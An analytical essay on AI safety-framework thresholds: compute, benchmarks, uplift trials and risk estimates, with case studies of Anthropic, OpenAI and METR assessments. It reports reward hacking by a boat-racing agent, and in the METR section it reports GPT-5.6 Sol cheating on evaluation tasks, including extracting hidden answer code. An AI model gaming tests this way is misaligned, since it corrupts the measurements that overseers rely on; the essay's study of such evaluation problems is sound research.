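| Training compute | Low, if the figure only has to pick out unusually large models | Very low, and possible before training | A large model has no dangerous skills | A small model has them |
| Benchmark score | Moderate, since somebody must write the tasks and link scores to danger | Low for questions, high for tasks that take people days | The model knows the answers but is little help in practice | Testers fail to draw out what the model can do |
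| Help in a controlled trial | High, since somebody must decide how much help matters | Very high, with months of work by many people | The trial removes obstacles that real attackers would face | The trial is too small, or its participants use the model badly |
| Estimated risk | Very high, since somebody must decide how much harm is acceptable | Very high, with little data to go on | Assessors consider what could happen and neglect how unlikely it is | Assessors overlook a route to harm |

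### Training compute

A compute threshold is easy to set because it doesn't have to mark the point at which models become dangerous. When President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, the largest models had used about half that or less, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. A model above that threshold would be larger than anything people had experience with. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a small specialised model could be dangerous in ways that a general model of the same size would not be.

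*Legal Considerations* calls compute a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, another article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains how such proxies fail. It borrows the term "misspecification" from AI research, where developers often reward a system for something easy to measure instead of what they want. For example, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to drive in circles collecting the same bonuses without ever finishing the race. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that doesn't serve the rule's purpose.

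American export controls on supercomputers relied on a numeric threshold that had to be raised repeatedly. The government wanted to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, so in 1991 it defined a supercomputer as any machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers made abroad were soon fast enough to make that figure pointless, and the Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. It raised the figure three more times in 2000, to 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original.

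Meanwhile, engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Raising the speed limit had helped when the problem was that individual machines were getting faster, but no limit on a single machine's speed could restrain a buyer who could join a hundred of them together. The government kept using the measure until 2006.

Better training methods and cheaper hardware make any fixed compute threshold for AI out of date. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5. As costs fall, more developers can afford to train models that cross the threshold but are no longer remarkable, while models below it become more capable. The threshold therefore becomes both overinclusive and underinclusive.

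Regulators can respond to more efficient training by changing the threshold's value, but two other techniques may make the quantity itself an unreliable measure, as clusters did. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers, which can pass on some of the large model's ability in a much shorter training run. OpenAI evidently considers this a threat, since its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions stronger protections against "unauthorized distillation". Developers can also let a finished model reason at length before it answers, which uses computing power that a training total doesn't include.

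The software around a model can also change its results. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's neutral software and 99.9% with a specialised layer, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The model's training compute was the same both times. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, and it is hard to measure how much any of these techniques has weakened the link between compute and danger.

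*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that lawmakers write a rule's purpose into its text, review the rule often and make it quick to amend. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues for oversight that can detect when its measures are failing. These remedies would help more when a threshold's value is outdated than when the quantity it measures no longer matters. Even so, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* accepts that the 2023 order almost certainly needed a proxy such as compute to work at all. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as an initial filter, to identify models that need a closer look.

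### Benchmark scores

A benchmark measures what a model can do instead of what went into it, which removes some of the guesswork. Developers must still infer danger from a score, and that inference is more reliable in one direction than the other.

In biology, for example, a model that can't answer questions about growing viruses is unlikely to teach anyone to grow one, so a low score used to be good evidence of low risk if the testers had tried hard and the model wasn't hiding its ability. A high score is much weaker evidence of high risk, since many people who know a lot of biology couldn't make a weapon. That is why the quick tests left Anthropic in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity".

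A similar thing has happened with autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long tasks alone. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. A model's 50% "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Measuring this is expensive because it requires skilled people. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

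The time horizon was informative while models were clearly below any worrying level. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range is less than a working day. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task prohibited. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's capability depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

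| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which may understate its ability. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a capable model.

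Suppose a company had promised stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours. METR's usual method would have put GPT-5.6 Sol well below that threshold, and the other two methods would have put it above. The company could have avoided a dispute by committing to the usual method in advance. But METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so the rule could still have given the wrong answer.

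METR relied on judgment instead. It considered other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. It therefore did not believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. In its own report, OpenAI placed all three GPT-5.6 models below High, the lower threshold. OpenAI has since judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets High.

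Uncertainty about how long people need for each task is another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to allow for it. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than others, by about as much as individuals usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then mean a true horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Since horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, an error of that size would trigger a 40-hour threshold about five months too early or too late.

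The rate of growth was much more stable in this reanalysis, changing by less than 10% in every variation. So a developer can use time horizons to forecast roughly when to have safeguards ready, but not to tell exactly which model needs them. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, describes a problem for anyone who wants to set a threshold. METR's new collection includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. For instance, models were asked to design evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).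 Progress continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

If tasks with checkable answers are the easiest to put into a benchmark, a time horizon probably overstates how much of a researcher's job a model can do. Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Internal data are also biased, because employees choose which tasks to give to AI. Still, a threshold meant to detect AI that can automate research could well be triggered too early if it relied only on benchmark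 time horizons.

### The help a model gives people

A controlled trial measures how much a model helps real users, so researchers don't have to guess this from a test score. They give some people access to the model, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public example in biology.

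The participants were 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no instructions beyond the goal of each task. A randomly chosen 76 of them could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

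The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial was too small to rule out a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and far fewer did. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need at least 300 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting it, by a rough calculation from the internet group's success rate.

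Other measures favoured the AI group. About 69% of its members succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. They also used a statistical model to combine all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

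A company would have trouble using this as a threshold. Suppose it had promised stronger safeguards for any model that made novices at least 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The estimate of 1.4 is below that line, but if the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, which fits the published figures, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 1.5. The company would also have had to choose the outcome in advance, because the results suggested that the model didn't help novices complete the central tasks but did help them progress through the steps.

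Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants began, which protects a trial against convenient reinterpretation much as a fixed threshold protects a safety framework. But after the study, while they still didn't know which participants had used AI, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success because limited supplies had made the original target impractical.

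The trial may understate the danger. It tested mid-2025 models, and better ones have appeared since. The participants had only four hours' training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. But the trial also removed obstacles that a real attacker would face. It supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and it split the project into separate, partly simplified tasks, so even a participant who completed every task might not be able to carry out the whole project alone.

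The trial does show why benchmark scores are hard to interpret. The models had done well on biology tests, yet about as many novices finished the central tasks without them as with them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice a wrong answer or to know what to ask next. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Experts might have got much more from the same models, so a trial on novices provides little evidence about thresholds for expert help.

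Even a larger budget can't fully prevent a trial's results from lagging behind new models. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model in the last weeks of this trial, so the AI group could use each one only for the time that remained. The paper appeared six months after the last session. Anthropic had the same problem with the laboratory trial it supported, because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

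### Estimated risk

A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself. Aviation and nuclear power have used such thresholds for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries leave the range between two such figures to judgment, and operators must reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

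Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating such a limit for AI. It is stated in terms of the harm society cares about, so it can't end up tied to a harmless capability. It can put biological and cyber dangers on the same scale, whereas separately chosen benchmark scores may allow far more risk in one area than in another. It also settles how much risk is acceptable before managers have a particular model to defend.

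The trouble is that somebody has to estimate the risk. A simple model shows what that involves. If a model doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, the risk it adds each year is approximately

a × s × (u − 1),

where a is the number of serious attempts per year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and u is the factor by which the model multiplies that chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that society accepts an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, that one group makes a serious attempt every ten years (a = 0.1), and that it would succeed once in 500 attempts (s = 0.002). The limit is then reached when u = 1.5. A company could adopt that as its capability threshold and measure it in a trial like Hong and colleagues'.

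But if there is one attempt every year, the threshold falls to 1.05, an effect too small for a trial of that size to detect. At one attempt per century, it rises to 6. Nobody outside a few intelligence agencies has much idea which of these rates is closest to the truth. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them.

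There is little historical data either, because the catastrophes in question haven't happened. Risk models for AI are also incomplete, and developers may not foresee every way a general-purpose system could cause harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk estimate into steps, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it, and giving each step to a different assessor. That would make it harder for anyone to adjust the total to suit the company, but it wouldn't supply the missing data.

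Even with good estimates, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues think governments have the most legitimate claim to set the limit for AI.

In 2024 they recommended defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. This approach could help even though the formula can't produce a trustworthy value of u, because a company using it has to state its assumptions about attackers, and a government with better information could correct them.

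### Which dangers have a usable number

Hacking is probably the danger that comes closest to being measurable with a number. A computer can check whether an attack on a test network succeeded, so a developer can repeat the test on every model, and different observers should agree on the result. The test still falls short of the real danger because real targets have people defending them, but this gap looks narrower than the one between passing a biology quiz and building a biological weapon.

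In biology, quick tests could rule out danger from weak models but can't show which strong ones are dangerous, and trials are too slow and imprecise to set a threshold. For autonomy, time horizons could support a finding of low risk for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but METR could not rely on them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sabotage by a model has no obvious numeric measure, because the danger depends heavily on the access people give the model and how closely they watch it.

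A number can mark the point at which a company loses its evidence that a model is safe, even if it can't mark the exact point at which the model becomes dangerous. A developer could promise stronger safeguards for any model that passes the quick biology tests, without claiming that every such model is dangerous. Anthropic reached much the same result by judgment in May 2025, when it adopted stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule the danger out. A numeric rule of this kind deliberately covers some models that aren't dangerous, so it makes sense when the safeguards are affordable. If the required response is to stop development, a false alarm costs far more, and a company would want better evidence than quick tests can provide.

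The evidence supports what defenders of judged criteria say about the state of the science, but it gives less reason to trust the judgments. Assessors who set aside an unreliable score still have to rely on other imperfect evidence. For example, METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on the long-term trend. That reasoning would fail for a model that broke sharply from the trend, which is when accuracy would matter most.

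The evidence also fits a combined approach, in which compute and benchmarks select the models that experts examine closely. But the benchmarks save money only while some models still fail them and can skip expert review. In biology, at least at Anthropic, models mostly no longer fail them.

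## How often a threshold is used before it is replaced

Even after a company finds a usable numeric threshold, it has to use it often enough to recover the cost of building the test. That depends on how many models the company assesses and how long the threshold lasts.

### How often companies check their models

On a conservative count, Anthropic assessed six models in 2026: Opus 4.6 in February, Mythos Preview in the spring, Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic sells its recent Mythos models in a more restricted version called Fable, but *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, so each pair counts once. Including two unreleased models that Anthropic assessed in August, and smaller updates such as Opus 5.5, would bring the total to about twelve.

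OpenAI assessed at least four releases. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated that model as High in cybersecurity in February. OpenAI then assessed the GPT-5.6 models in June, GPT-6 Astra by September, and GPT-6.2 Astra after that. The gaps in the version numbers suggest there were others.

Each assessment covers several thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, for example, concludes that the model has reached the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not the one for new weapons, and that the risk from automated AI research is still low. A company has to specify each threshold separately, however, so the n in Kaplow's formula is the number of models, not the number of conclusions.

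Some of these models needed much less assessment work than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a separate analysis of a newly released model only if it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. Anthropic doesn't say how many models met this condition, so p, the share that need a full assessment, is a guess.

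Companies rarely conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic adopted its stricter safeguards for known weapons in May 2025 and decided in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026). OpenAI reached three thresholds in 2026: High and then Critical in cybersecurity, and High in AI self-improvement. The formula should also count the times a company concludes "not yet", because the company still had to make the forecast and the assessment. Kaplow gives the same reason for not counting only the cases that reach a court.

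Unlike a speed limit, a capability threshold becomes less useful once it is crossed, because AI models mostly get more capable and the successors to a company's best model will usually cross it too. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and declared one Critical in September. For the roughly seven months in between, the main open question in that area was whether a model had reached Critical, and OpenAI assessed at least two models, GPT-5.6 and Astra. A precise number for Critical would have saved little work outside those months, because the answer was fairly obviously no before them and is now yes for OpenAI's strongest models.

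Capabilities don't always rise from one model to the next, however. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares scores on Anthropic's internal test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model scored 62.8%. Mythos Preview and the unreleased model would have crossed a 52% threshold, but Mythos 5 would not.

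### How long thresholds have lasted

Anthropic's policy has the longest public record of revisions. The table lists the changes to two kinds of threshold, taken from the policy's change log and update page.

| Version | In force from | AI research | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | None, though the policy had a threshold for models that replicate themselves | First version |
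| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development | No specific change |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits it in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress | Adds a threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No change | No change |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites it as two years of progress in one | Rewrites the thresholds, with separate ones for known and new weapons |
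| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Specifies that AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, must improve twice as fast | No change |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No change | No change |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No change | Revises the threshold for new weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing | No change |

The AI research threshold had four wordings before the current one. They lasted about five and a half months, eleven months, five weeks and fourteen weeks, an average of just over five months. Anthropic admits in the change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

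Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 lists the changes since the February report, including updates to the thresholds for AI research and new weapons, both of which the company's models were approaching. It lists no update to the known-weapons threshold, which the models had already reached.

Anthropic's revision of its new-weapons threshold may have changed whether its models met it. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people making such weapons and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant people but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to track the danger more closely, which may well be right. Mowshowitz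 thinks the narrower wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. He also expects any leading company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. If he is right, a threshold is most likely to be replaced just as it begins to matter, and a company that estimates n by counting future models will overestimate it.

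All of these thresholds are judged criteria. A number might last longer because it has no ambiguous wording to clarify, and the few numbers that companies have published did last somewhat longer. Anthropic's first testing schedule and safety buffer lasted thirteen months, during which the company finished one round of tests three days late and reported the lapse. The six-month schedule and fourfold compute trigger that followed lasted sixteen months, until the rewrite of February 2026. xAI's two conditions for deployment lasted about ten months.

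OpenAI has revised its framework less often. The first version, from December 2023, lasted about sixteen months. The second was also about sixteen months old when OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's unpublished "indicative thresholds" last as long as the text around them.

### How fast a test wears out

A company's threshold can become useless even if the company never changes it, because the test behind it can stop working. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch released Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no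 longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected edition with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Astra's score of 97.6% on 43 problems means it missed one.

Nobody regards skill at mathematics as a catastrophic danger in itself, but FrontierMath shows how quickly a hard test can become outdated. Suppose a company had promised in July 2025 to add safeguards once a model scored 50% on Tier 4. Eleven months later, the correction would have forced it to decide whether 50% on the new problems was equivalent to 50% on the old ones. Three months after that, its models would have been near the top of the scale, at 97.6%. The company could still have applied the threshold, but if it had learned in the meantime that a model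 scoring 50% was harmless, it would have had little room on the same test to set a new threshold above its models' scores.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with tests that bear on its own thresholds. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of AI research capability have saturated and no longer register gains. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks the policy named for measuring autonomy. It believed the new tasks gave a stronger assessment, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first.

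### Putting the counts into the formula

In the worked example, a numeric threshold cost an extra $6 million to specify and saved $0.95 million per model, so it needed to govern 6.3 models to break even. Those dollar figures are still invented, and so is the assumption that half of all models need a full assessment. The table multiplies the number of models assessed per year by the threshold's lifetime, and there is now some evidence for both. Its last column assumes that five companies share one threshold and each assess four models a year, which is a guess.

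| How long the threshold lasts | OpenAI alone (4 models a year) | Anthropic alone (6 a year) | Both together (10 a year) | Five companies (20 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months, like Anthropic's AI research wordings | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 10 months, like xAI's numbers | 3.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 13 months, like Anthropic's first testing schedule | 4.3 | 6.5 | 10.8 | 21.7 |
| 16 months, like OpenAI's first framework | 5.3 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 26.7 |

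OpenAI alone never reaches the 6.3 models needed to break even, and would have to keep a threshold for about nineteen months to do so. Anthropic barely breaks even if its threshold lasts thirteen months. Because the model counts are minimums, the table somewhat understates the case for numeric thresholds. At twelve models a year, Anthropic would need to keep a threshold for only a little over six months. However, many of the extra models would be smaller updates that a company can clear quickly, and including them would lower p and therefore the saving per model.

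Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its AI research threshold had become increasingly difficult, a problem it first noted when it released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. It assessed at least seven models from Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5.2. If all of them needed full assessments, p was 1 and a numeric threshold would have saved $1.7 million per model. The savings from four models would have covered its cost, and the savings from seven would have totaled $11.9 million.

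But Anthropic reworded the threshold three times in that period, so each of the four wordings applied to fewer than two of the seven models on average. If each wording had required a new $6 million test, specifying the numeric thresholds would have cost $24 million and saved about $12 million. If Anthropic could have kept its test and spent only $2 million on each revision, the total, including $6 million for the first wording, would have been $12 million, almost exactly the amount saved.

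The result therefore depends on whether a revision leaves the existing test usable. The July change to the AI research threshold altered which results count, and a company could apply it to measurements it already had. The May change to the weapons threshold altered the quantity being measured, so a trial that compares novices who have a model with novices who have a search engine can't show whether the model replaces a world-leading specialist.

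For some dangers, a numeric threshold can lose more money the more often it is used. The formula assumes that reading off a score is cheaper than weighing evidence. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks and 153 participants, and at six models a year Anthropic has a new one to assess about every two months. If a company had to run such a trial on each model, judging might well be cheaper than measuring, and the extra cost of judgment, e, would be negative. With e at −$1.5 million and the other figures unchanged, a numeric threshold would lose $0.55 million on every model, so keeping it longer would add to the loss. Frequent use favours numeric thresholds for dangers that a computer can test automatically, as with many hacking tasks.

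### Sharing one threshold

Sharing a threshold between companies reverses several of these results. If OpenAI and Anthropic used the same number, it would pay for itself in under eight months, so it would be worth specifying even if it lasted only ten months, which is too short for either company alone. With five companies, even the five months that Anthropic's AI research wordings typically last would be long enough. A more expensive test would still be hard to justify. If specifying the number cost an extra $20 million instead of $6 million, it would have to apply to 22 models to pay for itself, which would take two companies more than two years and five companies just over one year.

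If two companies use a threshold for ten months before it is replaced, the saving after paying for the test is about $1.9 million, which would not pay for much negotiation between competitors and their lawyers. If they use it for sixteen months, the saving is about $6.7 million.

Sharing a threshold among developers may also keep it useful for longer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart and Chinese models as generally six to twelve months behind. If the first company's model passes a threshold in September, it may still be unclear whether the second company's model will pass it in December, or a Chinese developer's the following summer. Both could use a test that the leader no longer needs. By then, though, the questions may have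 leaked into training data, and the leader would have little reason to keep paying to maintain the test.

The companies would need to agree on how to run the test as well as on the number. A single tester would avoid much of that negotiation. Amodei has proposed that government agencies or licensed outside organisations test every leading company's models. Such a tester would specify a threshold once and apply it across the industry, much as a legislature does with a speed limit. Anthropic hopes its industry-wide recommendations will become more specific over time.

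A shared number would also be harder to change. Anthropic could rewrite its AI research threshold within five weeks because it needed nobody else's consent, but five companies, or a regulator that must consult them, might take a year. Under the formula, this longer period of use is a gain because the number governs more models. But if the number was wrong from the start, every company repeats the mistake on every model until they agree to fix it.

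## Who judges, at what cost, and with what bias

Kaplow's adjudicator has no stake in the case, whereas a developer under a voluntary safety framework judges its own models. Companies make most of these decisions out of public view, but three decisions are documented well enough to compare the company's judgment with the result a fixed numeric threshold would have given.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

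Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had prepared for models able to give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical or biological weapons. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold, as it had done for earlier models, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed it.

A fixed threshold would have given different results depending on the test it used. A pass mark on Anthropic's quick biology tests would probably have required the safeguards, since its models were beginning to pass most of them. Anthropic had also run a small trial in which people drafted plans for obtaining a biological weapon. According to the Opus 4 system card, participants who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. A threshold of twice the internet-only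 score would have required the safeguards, but a threshold of three times that score would not. Anthropic had little evidence for preferring either figure.

Judgment let the company act on its doubt without resolving it first. The decision doesn't seem to have delayed the company much, since it announced the safeguards and the model on the same day.

The safeguards then failed in a way that no threshold could have prevented. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026, which left 133 million chats unfiltered, according to The Next Web. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company did not notice the gap for eleven months, and it then raised its rating of the past risk from known weapons, but not above "low". A company that judges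 its own models also checks its own filters, and outsiders could not have noticed that these were off.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Less than a month later, on 1 September, it announced that it believed the model was Critical.

Hacking comes closer than other dangers to having a usable numeric threshold, so a rule would have been more practical here than in biology. If OpenAI had promised to treat a model as Critical once it broke into five of twenty well-defended test systems through previously unknown flaws, it would have known whether the model qualified as soon as the tests ended. Critics could have disputed only the choice of systems and the figure of five. But the rule would have required nothing until then. OpenAI tightened its controls in August, while testing was still under way,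 because it treated an open question as a reason for caution.

That caution had a downside, since OpenAI also paused some of its training that month. The company doesn't seem to have published how many people worked on the assessment, or enough evidence for an outsider to repeat it. It didn't need anyone outside the company to agree before it called Astra Critical, and it could have decided the opposite on its own too.

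### Anthropic's AI research threshold, November 2026

Anthropic's decision about AI research is the best documented of the three because it appeared in a legal filing, five days after an outside group published its own study of the same question. A model meets the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet the threshold without such a model if its AI systems improve twice as fast as they normally would and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup.

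In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. On 26 October it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, and a week later it amended the prospectus to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner, who compared the three versions, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

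The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November, one day before that amendment. In it, Anthropic says it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". The company assessed a single model in the card and the direction of its research in the filing.

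METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The table shows METR's figures beside Anthropic's own, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace of progress, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, models up to 15 July | Less than 2 |
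| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| METR's main benchmark estimate, since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same estimate with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

If Anthropic had written a rule that applied once benchmark scores grew at twice the earlier rate, it would not have applied in November on METR's main estimate of 1.9 times, although the margin of error is many times larger than the shortfall. The rule would also have had to specify which models count. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, released models alone can be read as showing one jump and otherwise steady progress, and the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

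A rule based on researchers' productivity would have given a very different answer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Their estimate with Mythos 5 a few months earlier was about half that. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but if Anthropic had not ruled out this reading of its threshold in April, these estimates would have put the company far past it by the summer.

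Judgment added an assessment of what caused the acceleration, which a benchmark can't provide. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If so, METR's main estimate implies that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That is enough under the policy, which requires only that AI account for a substantial part. A rule requiring AI to double the pace by itself would not yet apply.

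Judgment also let Anthropic look ahead. Benchmark scores describe models whose research is already finished, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened. A decision based on expected progress can leave time to prepare, but outsiders can hardly check it. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them.

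The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff over those eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, and included about fifteen interviews. At an invented cost of $10,000 per person-week, that is roughly $275,000, well below the extra $1.5 million per assessment in the worked example. That estimate excludes the time of Anthropic's staff, whose August report alone ran to 186 pages.

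Delay may be the bigger drawback. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the 15 July cut-off, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models.

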